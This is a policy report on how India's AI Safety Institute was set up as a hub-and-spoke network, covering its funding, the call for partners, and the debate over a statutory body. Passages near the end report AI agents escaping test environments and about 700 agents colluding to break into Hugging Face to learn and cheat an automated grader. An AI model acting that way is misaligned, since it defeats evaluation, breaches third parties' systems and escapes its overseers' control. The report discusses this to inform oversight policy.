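# The IndiaAI Safety Institute: hub-and-spoke network or independent statutory body

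## What did India announce in January 2025?

On 30 January 2025 in New Delhi, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute, a government-backed organisation for research on the risks of artificial intelligence. The institute is part of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of about ₹10,372 crore (roughly ₹104 billion) over five years. It was planned as a hub-and-spoke network, in which a small central office (the hub) would assign most of the work to universities, research bodies and companies (the spokes).

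People disagree about whether such a network is enough of an institution. Some want a body with its own Act of Parliament, independence from the ministry, guaranteed funding, or the power to compel companies to cooperate. Others doubt that India has an institute at all. On 1 October 2026, twenty months after the announcement, the Hindustan Times ran an opinion piece whose headline, *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, implies that there is none.

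Since 2023, the term "AI safety institute" has meant a public body that tests AI models for risk, develops ways of measuring that risk and advises government. The short definition in the Hindustan Times piece covers only testing and measurement. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024), an essay from the Delhi think tank Carnegie India, gives equal prominence to advice. It describes bodies that lend governments technical expertise and help them write policy according to risk. Neither description requires an institute to have the power to give orders.

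### How the idea reached India

The model for national AI safety institutes came from Britain. In November 2023 the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which concentrated on "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Until then, according to Mohanty and Bharadwaj, companies had only briefed officials on the dangers of their own products. At Bletchley the participating companies committed to independent testing, which gave governments a reason to employ people who could do it. The UK government put £100 million of initial funding into its AI Safety Institute and called it the first publicly backed organisation of its kind. The United States, Japan and Singapore followed within months. These bodies differed from the start in their place in government and their powers. The EU's AI Office, for instance, had legal powers that the British institute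 lacked.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, India did not join the ten countries and the European Union that endorsed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) on 21 May. That statement was the basis for an international network of institutes. A day later, India joined 26 other countries and the EU in the AI Seoul Summit's broader *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Mohanty and Bharadwaj took this as a sign of political appetite for a national institute, which is perhaps generous, since such a broad statement commits its signatories to very little. They also argued, more practically, that a country without an institute would find it hard to stay involved in the international discussion.

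Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported in September that Indian industry feared the institute would become another office for companies to deal with, because sceptics saw its foreign counterparts as rule-making bodies. That was true of the EU's office but not of Britain's. The fear helps explain how the government approached the next step.

On 7 October 2024 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) held a consultation meeting chaired by Abhishek Singh, an additional secretary in the ministry and chief executive of the IndiaAI Mission. The ministry had sent questions beforehand to Meta, Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI, to industry associations such as Nasscom, to several Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), and to a few consulting firms and civil society groups. This account comes from OdishaBytes' *Indian Govt Mulls Setting Up An Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*,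 which summarises a Hindustan Times report based on six unnamed people. According to them, officials told attendees that the institute would help set standards and guidelines and would not act as a regulator.

Digital Empowerment Foundation, one of the invited groups, reproduced seven of the questions in its *Inputs for the Discussion towards AI Safety Institute's Stakeholder Consultation* (2024). They cover the institute's objectives, its organisational structure, Indian-made safety tools, partners at home and abroad, and its role in global standards. The question on structure is what arrangement would best support the institute's "mission and scalability". None is about whether the institute should have a founding law or any legal powers. The ministry seems to have settled that point, or at least chosen not to raise it, before the meeting.

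The hub-and-spoke idea was also circulating by then. Jameela Sahiba of The Dialogue, a Delhi policy group, recommended it later that month in Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Safety Institute*. Several participants favoured a version of it at a roundtable that the law firm Ikigai Law held while the institute was still a proposal. Ikigai Law's *India's AI Safety Institute* (2025) also records a consensus at the roundtable against giving the institute regulatory powers.

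### The question in Parliament

In December Derek O'Brien, an opposition member of the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, sought a written answer from the government on the institute's role and membership. He asked whether the government saw the institute "as an advisor and not a regulator", and whether it had settled a procedure for choosing the institute's members. For each question, he requested details if the answer was yes and reasons if it was no.

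MeitY's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) is the reply Jitin Prasada gave as minister of state on 20 December 2024. It runs to several pages but answers neither point. Prasada addressed all four parts of the question together. He began with India's place in Stanford University's ranking of national AI strength and its 24 per cent share of projects on the software platform GitHub. He then went through the seven pillars of the IndiaAI Mission and listed 27 towns that were to get data laboratories. He mentioned the institute only at the end, writing that the government had held a consultation on the institute's "framework, scope, and operational model" and wanted it to be a key pillar of AI governance.

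The omission is odd, because describing the institute as an adviser would have matched what officials had reportedly told technology companies ten weeks earlier. The ministry may not have made a final decision, or it may have seen no benefit in committing itself. When the announcement came six weeks later, the government had still not told Parliament on the record whether the institute would have powers.

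### The announcement of 30 January 2025

Vaishnaw announced the institute alongside other measures. The main news was that the government had arranged for researchers and start-ups to rent more than 18,000 graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models, at subsidised rates. The government also invited proposals to build Indian foundation models and listed 18 AI applications that had won funding.

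MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025) briefly describes the institute, whose stated purpose is "to address AI risks & Safety Challenges". The institute will work with academia, start-ups, industry and government departments, and conduct "indigenous" research and development on Indian datasets, suited to India's social, economic, cultural and linguistic diversity. The IndiaAI Mission will incubate it. Research institutions and private companies will join the hub and take up projects under the Mission's Safe and Trusted AI pillar, which funds safety work.

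The mandate's most distinctive feature is its emphasis on Indian data and languages. Sahiba had argued for this in Tech Policy Press, reasoning that the harms of AI differ between cultures and that an Indian institute should look for those that arise in India. The ministry did not say that the institute would test AI models itself or advise government, which are both functions in the usual definition. In a post the same day, reproduced by The Week (2025), the ministry said the purpose was to enable researchers and developers "to develop tools, frameworks and processes for AI safety". This describes a body that funds and convenes research more than a testing laboratory.

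The eight projects that the ministry listed as already selected under the pillar fit this reading. Three deal with bias or fairness, including one at the National Institute of Technology Raipur on bias in medical systems and a fairness certification process from IIIT Delhi, an information technology institute, and the government's Telecommunication Engineering Center. Another is a toolkit from Civic Data Labs that lets citizens help audit algorithms. Only two of the descriptions mention large generative models. IIT Jodhpur is working on "machine unlearning", which removes specific things a trained model has learned, and Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, a university, is looking for gaps in how existing frameworks test language models. All eight had appeared in the annex to the MeitY answer of 20 December, so the institute took over projects that predated it.

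In a second official text that evening, the Press Information Bureau's *With robust and high end Common computing facility in place* (2025), the government added that India was establishing the institute by "adopting a techno-legal approach", but it did not explain the phrase.

Neither text gives the institute a legal form, a budget, a head, a staff or any powers. Brevity doesn't explain these omissions, because the MeitY release has pages of annexes with details as specific as the lowest bid for an hour on a single AMD MI300X chip, which was ₹210.28.

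Official statements disagree on whether the institute exists. On 30 January 2025 the ministry wrote that the institute "will be set up". In its May 2025 call for partner institutions, IndiaAI wrote that the institute "has been established". The January texts are evidence only of a decision to create an institute.

Many descriptions of the institute call it "virtual", but the word does not appear in either government release of 30 January or in IndiaAI's own article of the following day, *India Takes the Lead* (2025). A February policy newsletter, AI Knowledge Consortium's *Neural Network* (2025), reported that the government had designed the institute "as a virtual hub". More than a year later, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) was still using "hub-and-spoke" and not "virtual". On this evidence, the word comes from commentators rather than the ministry, though it is a reasonable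 inference from an announcement that mentioned no premises or staff.

### Who stands above the institute

There are more layers between the ministry and the institute than the announcement suggests. The ministry oversees the Digital India Corporation, which contains a unit called the IndiaAI Independent Business Division. That unit carries out the IndiaAI Mission, which has seven pillars, including computing, datasets, skills and start-up finance. The institute sits within the seventh, Safe and Trusted AI.

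According to Digital India Corporation's *Organization Profile*, the corporation is a not-for-profit company, not a government department. The ministry set it up under Section 8 of the Companies Act 2013, which covers companies that put any profit back into their stated purposes and pay no dividends. It was called Media Lab Asia until September 2017. It is a separate legal entity and can sign contracts and hire people in its own name. None of the January documents lists a separate registration for the institute, so on paper it began as a line of work inside a division of the corporation.

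The division has "independent" in its title but is not independent of the ministry. Singh was both additional secretary in the ministry and chief executive of IndiaAI, so the official who chaired the consultation on the institute's design also ran the programme that was to house it.

The word "incubated" may mean that the ministry expected the institute to leave the Mission one day, as a start-up is supposed to leave an incubator. The ministry gave no date for this and did not say what the institute would become. The Mission itself has a "four-year sunset clause", according to the Press Information Bureau release, which gives no starting date. If the four years run from early 2025, they end at about the same time as the five years from March 2024. An institute that exists only as part of the Mission would then need a new government decision to continue.

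### Four legal forms, and four separate demands

Indian law offers roughly four ways to set up such a body. The first two create what this report calls an executive body, meaning one that the government can restructure or close without Parliament's approval.

| Legal form | What creates it | Who can change or close it | Can it compel a company to act? | Indian example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of a ministry | A government order | The government | Not unless a separate law gives it powers | National Informatics Centre |
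| Registered society or non-profit company | Registration under the Societies Registration Act or the Companies Act | Its members, which in practice can mean the ministry that founded it | No | Digital India Corporation |
| Statutory body without powers | An Act of Parliament | Parliament | No | The IITs |
| Statutory regulator | An Act of Parliament | Parliament | Yes, within the limits of its Act | Securities and Exchange Board of India |

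A body can have its own Act and still have no authority over outsiders, as the IITs show. People who call for a "stronger" institute tend to conflate several goals, each of which can be achieved without the others.

O'Brien asked about legal powers, such as the right to demand information, issue binding orders or impose penalties. These powers have to come from a law, but the body that uses them need not be separate. For example, the EU's AI Office enforces the Artificial Intelligence Act from inside the European Commission.

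A dedicated statute would fix the institute's functions and stop a later minister from closing it by order. It need not give the institute any power over companies, and it would not by itself make the institute independent. Independence depends on who appoints and dismisses the head, who chooses the work, and whether staff can publish findings that embarrass the government. An Act can leave all of those decisions with the ministry. A society or company with an outside board and a firm right to publish could be quite independent without an Act, as long as the ministry respected the arrangement.

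The cabinet's approval of a five-year total did not secure the Mission's yearly funding. The government allocated the Mission ₹551.75 crore for 2024-25. The AI Knowledge Consortium newsletter reports that the government later cut this by more than two-thirds, to ₹173 crore, because the Mission had spent too little, and then allotted ₹2,000 crore for 2025-26. If an Act left the institute's budget to the same yearly process, its funding could swing in the same way.

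## How does the network work, and how much of it exists?

On 9 May 2025, a little over three months after the announcement, IndiaAI published a call for partner institutions that describes the network in much more detail. It lists four tasks for the institute, none of which is enforcement: developing Indian tools and benchmarks to reduce AI risk, writing frameworks and guidelines suited to India, training people, and preparing the country for "next-generation AI systems".

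### The call for partners

Almost any Indian organisation with AI expertise and its own infrastructure could apply, including universities, research bodies, government agencies, trusts, start-ups and companies. The main exception was foreign-owned firms. According to the grants website fundsforNGOs, Indian citizens or people of Indian origin had to own at least 51 per cent of an applicant company, which could not be a subsidiary of a foreign corporation. That rule excludes Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, all of which the ministry had consulted seven months earlier. It seems sensible to stop the developers of leading models from becoming the institute's own testers, but the rule also means that the institute would need a separate agreement with each developer to test anything it has not released.

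Applicants first chose where they wanted to help from the call's seven areas: safety research, law and ethics, data standards, training, product development, testing and evaluation, and metrology (the science of measurement). Each organisation could send one proposal of up to 20 pages, alone or with others. The hub would then select partners and divide the work among them. According to fundsforNGOs, the hub would consider each partner's expertise, the areas it had offered to cover, its detailed proposal for each area, the make-up of its team, and the institute's own work plan. IndiaAI calls each partner's scope of work "dynamic", so the hub could change an assignment later. In an ordinary research grant, by contrast, researchers carry out the project they proposed.

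Each partner would set up an IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell, a dedicated internal unit, to do its assigned work. IndiaAI describes the Cells as the institute's "decentralised capacity". They would make up most of the institute rather than serve as outposts of a large laboratory in Delhi.

Kumar, in *India Opens Call for Partners to Build Safe & Trusted AI Ecosystem*, an article on a start-up news site, gives the conditions for a Cell:

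- Its leader must have more than ten years' experience in AI.
- It must have at least three technical staff, one of whom works at the ministry in New Delhi.
- The partner must cover at least half of the total cost.
- The partner cannot spend IndiaAI's money on hardware.

IndiaAI's web page for the call does not include these conditions and refers applicants to a separate guidelines document, so the staffing numbers and the cost share rest on Kumar's account. The hardware ban is easier to trust because IndiaAI's *Call for Expression of Interest on Stress Testing Tool*, the official guidelines for a different grant, contains the same ban and the same rule on Indian ownership.

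IndiaAI extended the application deadline from 9 June 2025 to 9 July, without giving a reason on the page. Public bodies often extend deadlines, so this is only weak evidence that too few good applications had arrived. Applicants had to send questions to a ministry mailbox that, judging by its name, belonged to a fellow working on the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum. IndiaAI does not appear to have published the names of any partners or Cells since.

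### What ten Cells would supply

Suppose IndiaAI had approved ten Cells, each costing ₹2 crore in total. Under the conditions Kumar reported, the two sides would contribute as follows.

| Contribution | One Cell | Ten Cells | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public money from IndiaAI | At most ₹1 crore | At most ₹10 crore | IndiaAI |
| Matching money | At least ₹1 crore | At least ₹10 crore | Partners |
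| Leaders with over ten years' experience | 1 | 10 | Partners |
| Technical staff at the partner institutions | At least 2 | At least 20 | Partners |
| Technical staff at the ministry | 1 | 10 | Partners |
| Computers and other hardware | Whatever the partner has | Whatever the partners have | Partners |

If the leader is counted separately from the three technical staff, which is one reading of Kumar's wording, the institute would have at least 40 people, a respectable size for a new research body. The ten people at the ministry could in effect staff the hub, with their home institutions paying at least half of the cost.

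This arrangement is a good deal for the government but demanding for the partners. A public university would have to find ₹1 crore for work that someone else chooses and can change. A company might find the money more easily, especially if it sells AI products or audits and wants to help write the benchmarks.

### The money behind it

IndiaAI's ₹10 crore in this example would use up about half of the Mission's safety budget. Over five years, the Safe and Trusted AI pillar gets ₹20.46 crore of the Mission's ₹10,371.92 crore, or 0.2 per cent. Computing gets ₹4,563.36 crore, and overheads and contingency get ₹102.69 crore, five times as much as safety. The ministry gave these budget figures to Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, which published them in March 2026 in *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues*.

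The breakdown has no separate line for the institute. If the ₹2 crore in the example were the annual cost of a Cell, ten Cells would use up the pillar's budget in about two years, leaving nothing for research grants or hub staff salaries.

Still, ₹20.46 crore is poor evidence of what the government would now pay for an institute, because nobody seems to have set this budget with one in mind. The breakdown adds up exactly to the total the cabinet approved in March 2024, so it probably dates from then, ten months before Vaishnaw's announcement. The pillar's description in the same submission mentions tools, guidelines and self-assessment checklists, but no institute.

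The Mission as a whole has had trouble spending its money. The same committee examined the ministry's budget for 2026-27 and noted that the ministry had asked for ₹2,000 crore for the Mission and received ₹1,000 crore. That was half of the original allotment for 2025-26. By December 2025 the ministry had spent ₹256 crore of the 2025-26 money. The committee put this at 32 per cent of the revised allocation, which works out at ₹800 crore.

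The unspent ₹544 crore was more than 26 times the safety pillar's five-year budget. The government would have had to approve any transfer between pillars, and may not have wanted one. But a general shortage of funds in the Mission can't explain why the institute has been slow to appear.

### Thirteen research projects

The pillar's visible spending has been on research. The eight projects that the ministry listed in January 2025 came from a first round of funding. IndiaAI opened a second round on 10 December 2024, so both rounds began before the institute was announced. Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025), published on 7 October, lists five winners from more than 400 proposals. Only about one proposal in eighty was selected, so there was no shortage of interested researchers.

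Three of the five projects aim to detect deepfakes, which are convincing fake recordings or images made with AI. IIT Jodhpur is working on one with IIT Madras. IIT Mandi and Himachal Pradesh's state forensic service are building another, which also covers forged signatures, and IIT Kharagpur is developing a tool to detect fake voices in real time. In the fourth project, Digital Futures Lab and Karya are measuring gender bias in language models for agriculture. The fifth, by the company Globals ITES and IIIT Dharwad, is Anvil, a tool for penetration testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weak points.

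All of this differs from testing a model, in which an institute gets access to a particular system, looks for dangerous or faulty behaviour, and passes the results to the developer, the government or the public. A research grant produces a tool or a paper. An evaluator might one day use Anvil on a commercial chatbot, but someone would still have to choose the chatbot, arrange access, run the attacks and decide what to do with the findings.

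Under IndiaAI's guidelines, for example, the stress-testing grant pays at most ₹1 crore for one year to develop tools that measure how AI systems cope with cyber-attacks, corrupted data or sudden surges in traffic. Testing large models takes a lot of computing time, but IndiaAI provides none to grantees, which is odd given that computing is the Mission's largest expense.

The grant conditions also affect independence. IndiaAI requires a progress report at least every six months, and its chief executive has the final decision in disputes. Researchers need approval before they collaborate with a foreign partner. They may publish their results as long as they acknowledge IndiaAI, send it a copy and first protect anything they intend to patent. IndiaAI can take over the intellectual property without compensation "in the interest of Indian sovereignty". The call for partners also bound applicants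 to grant-in-aid terms, so Cells would probably work under similar conditions. Researchers have more freedom to publish than one might expect from a ministry programme, but a partner that depends on the hub for its next assignment could still hesitate to embarrass it.

Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026) reports that on 7 October 2026 Sudeep Shrivastava, the Mission's chief operating officer, put the number of projects under the pillar at 13, the same total as after the second round a year earlier. At the same event Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark till date". The agriculture project is supposed to produce one, so his complaint is more about the lack of finished work than about what the Mission has chosen to fund. His remark is harder to dismiss as an outsider's because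 IIT Jodhpur leads two of the 13 projects.

### Does the institute exist?

IndiaAI's statement of May 2025 that the institute "has been established" should have settled the matter. Later official texts point in both directions.

On 5 November 2025 the ministry launched a national framework for AI (Press Information Bureau, 2025). The framework, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), assigns strategic oversight to two new bodies, an AI Governance Group and a Technology and Policy Expert Committee. It assigns "technical validation & safety research" to the institute and treats the institute as ready to start.

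The government's summary three months later is less clear. Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), dated 15 February, lists the institute among the "new national institutions" that the drafting committee wants the government to establish. The committee also asks the government to give the institute "adequate resources" for research, draft standards, testing methods and benchmarks, and for technical guidance to regulators and industry. The second request implies that the institute already exists. The summary's short-term plan includes creating the other two bodies but does not mention the institute. In March 2026, New India Samachar said the institute "is working" to build AI safety and trust.

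Job adverts are better evidence than any of these, because IndiaAI had to tell applicants what remained to be done. The advert for the institute's director appeared on 20 May 2026 (Digital India Corporation, 2026). The duties listed in IndiaAI's *Director* (2026) include "finalisation of its scope of work", recruiting a team, and making the hub-and-spoke model operational by "establishing and managing structured partnerships".

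So a year after the call for partners, the institute had no final scope of work. The hub probably had no work plan to divide among partners, and the Cells probably had none to carry out. The advert does commit the institute to testing more directly than the January 2025 announcement did. The director is to oversee evaluations of AI models and red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to expose its flaws. The post is on contract, and the director must bring problems to a "competent authority" that the advert does not identify.

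Indian Mandarins' *UIDAI CEO gets additional charge of CEO AI Mission* (2026) reported on 2 June that the Mission had been without a chief executive since Abhishek Singh left the ministry. The government gave the post as an additional duty to Saurabh Vijay, who runs the authority that issues Aadhaar, India's biometric identity number. That may account for some of the delay.

In September IndiaAI was looking for a general manager for the whole safety pillar, with applications due by the 21st. One duty listed in IndiaAI's *General Manager* is to support the institute's "establishment and build-out", including its "institutional design", so the design was still open twenty months after the announcement.

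On 7 October, six days after the Hindustan Times opinion piece, Shrivastava more or less conceded its point. Business Standard reports that the Mission intends to add safety projects after the "formal constitution" of the institute. The phrase is the newspaper's paraphrase, but Shrivastava is also a joint secretary in the ministry, and the remark fits both adverts. No public announcement of the institute's formal constitution appears to have followed by early December 2026.

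The official statements conflict less if "established" meant only that the ministry had created a heading in the Mission's programme. In that sense, the institute has existed since the first half of 2025. But most people would expect an institute to have a head, staff and a founding document, and by that standard the evidence up to October 2026 suggests India did not yet have an institute.

The word "constitution" may also be a clue to the legal form. Indian ministries typically "constitute" committees and groups by order, without going to Parliament. The word would also fit the registration of a society or company, but it is a less natural way to describe passing an Act, so an executive body looks more likely than a statutory one.

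### The bodies that came first

The ministry moved faster on the other two bodies in the November guidelines. It set up the first under a slightly longer name, the AI Governance and Economic Group. *Government Constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)*, a notice from the National e-Governance Division (NeGD), calls this inter-ministerial group India's "central institutional mechanism" for developing and coordinating AI policy. On 18 April 2026 the ministry announced the expert committee that advises the group, according to Lokmat Times' *MeitY forms tech-policy panel to guide AI governance group* (2026).

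The expert committee advises the group on technical and policy questions, including regulation and India's part in international forums. AI safety institutes usually advise government, so the committee has taken on part of an institute's role. This could be a sensible division of labour, with the institute measuring and testing and the committee turning the results into policy. Without a working institute, though, the committee has to rely on evidence from elsewhere, including from the companies whose products it discusses.

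A planned consultation paper on AI regulation could affect the institute more. Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026) reports that on 8 October 2026 Vaishnaw promised a draft within 30 days. He said a law alone could not regulate AI and that industry would have to undertake "a bulk of these regulations".

According to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026), however, Vaishnaw told a conference two weeks later, on 23 October, that the risks of AI now warranted a law, months after the government had said it did not need one covering all sectors at that stage. The Malayalam-language daily Mathrubhumi (2026) also reported that consultations on legislation would begin within weeks.

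A general AI law would be the obvious place to give the institute a statutory basis or a right to demand information from developers. Vaishnaw has not publicly linked such a law to the institute. The themes listed on 8 October were safety and security, a "human-first" approach, skills, inclusion and limiting harm. They do not establish who would test models or what powers the testers would have.

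The 30 days ended in early November. On 6 December the paper was still unpublished, and the ministry blamed developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). In May, IndiaAI had listed tracking such developments and advising the government on them among the duties of the institute's director.

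## What are the arguments for a network and for a statutory body?

A general AI law could give the institute a statutory basis, but few of the people who want a stronger institute seem to have asked for one. Most want skilled testers, independence from the ministry or rules that bind companies.

### Who has asked for what

The main arguments for a network predate the January 2025 announcement. In June 2024 Mohanty and Bharadwaj argued for an institute without recommending a legal form. That September Rudra Chaudhuri (2024), in *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*, proposed a looser arrangement, hosted by a leading technology university or an incubator and linked to groups already working on AI. It need not be called an institute. Chaudhuri, then director of Carnegie India, wanted it to have no role in regulation, which he would leave to ministries and their committees.

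Sahiba, writing in October, wanted a well-funded advisory body whose spokes would include start-ups, large companies, universities, civil society and government. The roughly 20 people at Ikigai Law's roundtable, also held before the announcement, favoured voluntary standards and no enforcement.

Three days after Sahiba's essay, the same website published the opposing case in *AI Safety Institutes Crop Up Around the World* (Sridhar, 2024). Sriya Sridhar, who teaches at a law school in Chennai, argued that an institute with no regulatory power and no binding standards cannot provide meaningful scrutiny, because companies decide for themselves whether to comply. She asked for money and powers for regulators, not for a statutory institute. She was happy for an institute to support regulators who could enforce rules, but complained that India had no such regulators working on AI.

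In 2025 the debate turned to who would oversee the experts. A ministry subcommittee had proposed a technical secretariat inside the ministry. DAU and RegHorizon's *Comment on Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025) warned that such a body could favour the AI projects of the government or large technology companies, and suggested an oversight body drawn from academia, industry and civil society. Its warning was about the secretariat, but it also applies to an institute in the same ministry.

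Calls for a working institute grew between August and October 2026, after AI agents at several leading companies escaped their test environments. On 23 August, Lalitagauri Kulkarni's Business Standard column *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026) argued that India must be able to assess advanced models and decide when they are safe enough for Indian conditions. In September, *AI Is Moving From Chatbots To Agents* (Chatterjee, 2026) reported experts' calls for stronger testing and accountability. The Hindustan Times piece of 1 October carried a warning that if India waits, others will define AI safety for the developing world. Three days later, experts in Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026) called for rules specific to India.

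Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of the AI testing firm AiEnsured, came closest to demanding a statutory body. In Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026), he called for an independent regulator that could demand tests, investigate incidents, order fixes and delay releases. Such a regulator would need an Act, but he did not say it should be the IndiaAI institute. His firm would presumably benefit from compulsory testing. DT Next's *A roadmap to balance AI progress with accountability* mentions unnamed critics who wanted an AI ombudsman or a national regulator with investigative powers.

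| Who | When | What they wanted | Which of the four demands it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhuri | September 2024 | A university or incubator as host, with no part in regulation | Some independence; against legal powers |
| Sahiba | October 2024 | An advisory hub-and-spoke body with good funding and staff | Funding |
| Sridhar | October 2024 | Well-funded regulators that can enforce rules | Funding and legal powers, for regulators |
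| Ikigai Law roundtable | After the October 2024 consultation | Research, guidance and voluntary standards | None; against legal powers |
| DAU and RegHorizon | March 2025 | Outside oversight of the proposed secretariat | Independence |
| Padmanabhuni, in Business Standard | September 2026 | A regulator that can order tests and delay releases | Independence and legal powers, which imply an Act |

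Other proposals would bypass the institute. In The Wire, the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, called for binding duties for high-risk AI systems. Another institution could enforce these duties. NatStrat's *India's AI Gambit* recommends a national AI council chaired by the prime minister, which would take AI policy away from a single ministry but bring it closer to the top of government. By contrast, the Internet Governance Project (2025) told the subcommittee that AI is an extension of ordinary networked computing and does not need entirely new governance mechanisms.

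### The case for a network

A network can use people whom the government would struggle to hire. Participants at the Ikigai Law roundtable said the institute would probably be short of skilled staff, data and computing power, and wanted it to draw on regional centres, universities and industry. A central laboratory would have to recruit from the same small pool, which might weaken the university groups that train new researchers. The strong competition for IndiaAI's research grants suggests that many researchers would take part in a network. It is weaker evidence that they can test the most capable models, because building a good deepfake detector takes different skills from designing a good test of hacking ability.

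The argument from India's diversity is stronger. The country's constitution lists 22 languages, and a chatbot that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language. At an event described in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South*, Abhishek Singh, who ran the IndiaAI Mission, stressed the shortage of tools and benchmarks for multilingual settings. The roundtable participants also wanted specialists in fields such as farming and health, where a tester has to know the subject to recognise bad advice. Universities around the country could supply this language and subject expertise more easily than one office in Delhi.

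But this is a reason to spread the testers out, and has little bearing on the legal form of the body that employs them, because a statutory institute could hire the same universities. Padmanabhuni wants testing to cover regional accents, caste, religion and class, and also wants a regulator with the power to delay a release.

A network can also start without legislation. Vision IAS's *Designing India's AI Safety Institute* (2025), a summary of an opinion piece in The Hindu, presents the institute as a way to address risks without relying on regulations that may be out of date. But the ministry has made slow progress since the announcement, so the network has not yet had the speed that is supposed to be one of its main advantages.

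A law would probably have taken even longer. On 9 July 2026 S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, said it would begin consultations and drafting, according to Nadkarni (2026), in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. Five months later the ministry had not even published its consultation paper. A bill would still have to be drafted, approved by the cabinet and passed by both houses of Parliament, and the new body would then have to recruit staff.

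The last argument is that developers can more easily trust testers who cannot fine them, because showing an unreleased model to a government is then less risky. Some participants at the roundtable thought a clear division of roles would make companies more willing to talk. Mohanty and Bharadwaj expected companies to support an institute because national testing capacity could "help counteract burdensome regulation".

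That support is useful but calls for caution, since some companies may back a weak institute hoping to avoid strong rules. Industry also took part in the roundtable, and Ikigai Law advises technology businesses, so the roundtable was not a neutral sample.

Trust also depends on who receives the results. The institute may have no power to punish, but the ministry above it issues formal notices to technology companies. Nadkarni describes how, in July 2026, the ministry was awaiting replies from WhatsApp and other platforms about the risk of fraud from a new username feature. A company might reasonably fear that a weakness it disclosed to the institute would soon appear in a ministry notice. Chaudhuri's version, based in a university, would be more distant from the ministry than the government's network is.

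### The objections to a network

The network's position inside the ministry creates a conflict of interest. The IndiaAI Mission exists to build the country's AI industry, and its own institute would judge the results. According to government figures from late July 2026, cited by Nadkarni, the Mission had selected 20 proposals for Indian models, 12 of them for large language models, and approved 9.3 million hours of processor time across 237 projects. If the institute found a serious fault in one of those models, it would embarrass the programme that funds it.

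A network would also have difficulty overseeing government systems. In *From Guidelines to Law*, Jeet Pattanaik (2026) describes Samagra Vedika, a data-matching system in the state of Telangana. It confused a widow's late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner of a similar name, and the family lost its subsidised rice. Thousands of other families were dropped and had to prove they were poor enough for help. Pattanaik wants an AI law to hold the state to the same standard as business. A network of grant recipients has no right to inspect such a system, and universities that depend on public money may be reluctant to ask for access.

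A statute would not necessarily fix this, because the ministry would draft it and could keep control for itself. Sridhar points to the Data Protection Board, India's privacy enforcement body, which Parliament gave much weaker powers than earlier drafts of the law had proposed. The ministry could issue an order now giving the institute an outside board and a right to publish, but it could also withdraw both by order. Pattanaik makes a similar complaint about India's existing AI rules, which one ministry can issue and reverse without a vote in Parliament. An Act has an advantage here, provided it contains the right protections when passed.

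Partners can also have conflicts of interest. IndiaAI invited private companies to join the hub, and university laboratories often take money from industry. A Cell might have to test a model made by its sponsor or its sponsor's main rival. A company could also help write a benchmark that favours its own product.

Ordinary rules could deal with much of this. The hub could make partners declare their funding, bar them from assessing companies they have ties to, and have two Cells run each important test. Anulekha Nandi (2025), of the Delhi think tank Observer Research Foundation, recommends common auditing standards and legal liability for auditors. Liability might need legislation, but that law would apply to every auditor, and the institute would not need its own Act. A statutory institute that hired outside laboratories would face the same conflicts.

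The objection about staff is harder to answer. Ravindran and Joshi (2026) wrote in *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* on 20 September that India's governance framework was well designed but lacked experts "whose day job is to independently measure, monitor and inspect". B. Ravindran has unusual standing on this point because he runs the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, the kind of group a network would depend on, and headed the ministry's subcommittee on AI governance (SFIT Library, 2025). Ravindran and Joshi also call for mandatory incident reporting.

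Their main example is an escape by AI agents that began inside a leading AI company. During an evaluation on nearly 900 security puzzles, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Over around five days, some 700 of them worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts much of the world's open AI research. They were trying to learn how the automated grader worked so that they could cheat it. The developer needed about two months, and Hugging Face's disclosure, to fully understand what had happened.

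Staff at a Cell would still work for a university or company, which would set their priorities and career ladder. They could design good tests for Hindi or Tamil, but they might not be able to watch a thousand agents around the clock. The incident also suggests a danger in the network itself. Ravindran and Joshi note that testers have to switch off a model's safeguards to measure its full abilities. If ten institutions ran such tests on their own computers, a dangerous model would have ten places to escape from. One well-guarded facility seems safer for that work, even if universities keep the language tests.

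A 2026 essay in ThePrint argues more generally that expertise builds up in a lasting corps of specialists, and that India has never created one for an advanced technology. A statute could create a permanent body to employ such a corps. It could also make hiring harder, because Indian public bodies often have fixed pay scales and recruit slowly, while AI companies pay far more and hire quickly. Sahiba praised Britain for running its institute like a start-up inside government, with flexible staffing. A permanent central team seems necessary, but steady funding and freedom to hire matter more for it than an Act.

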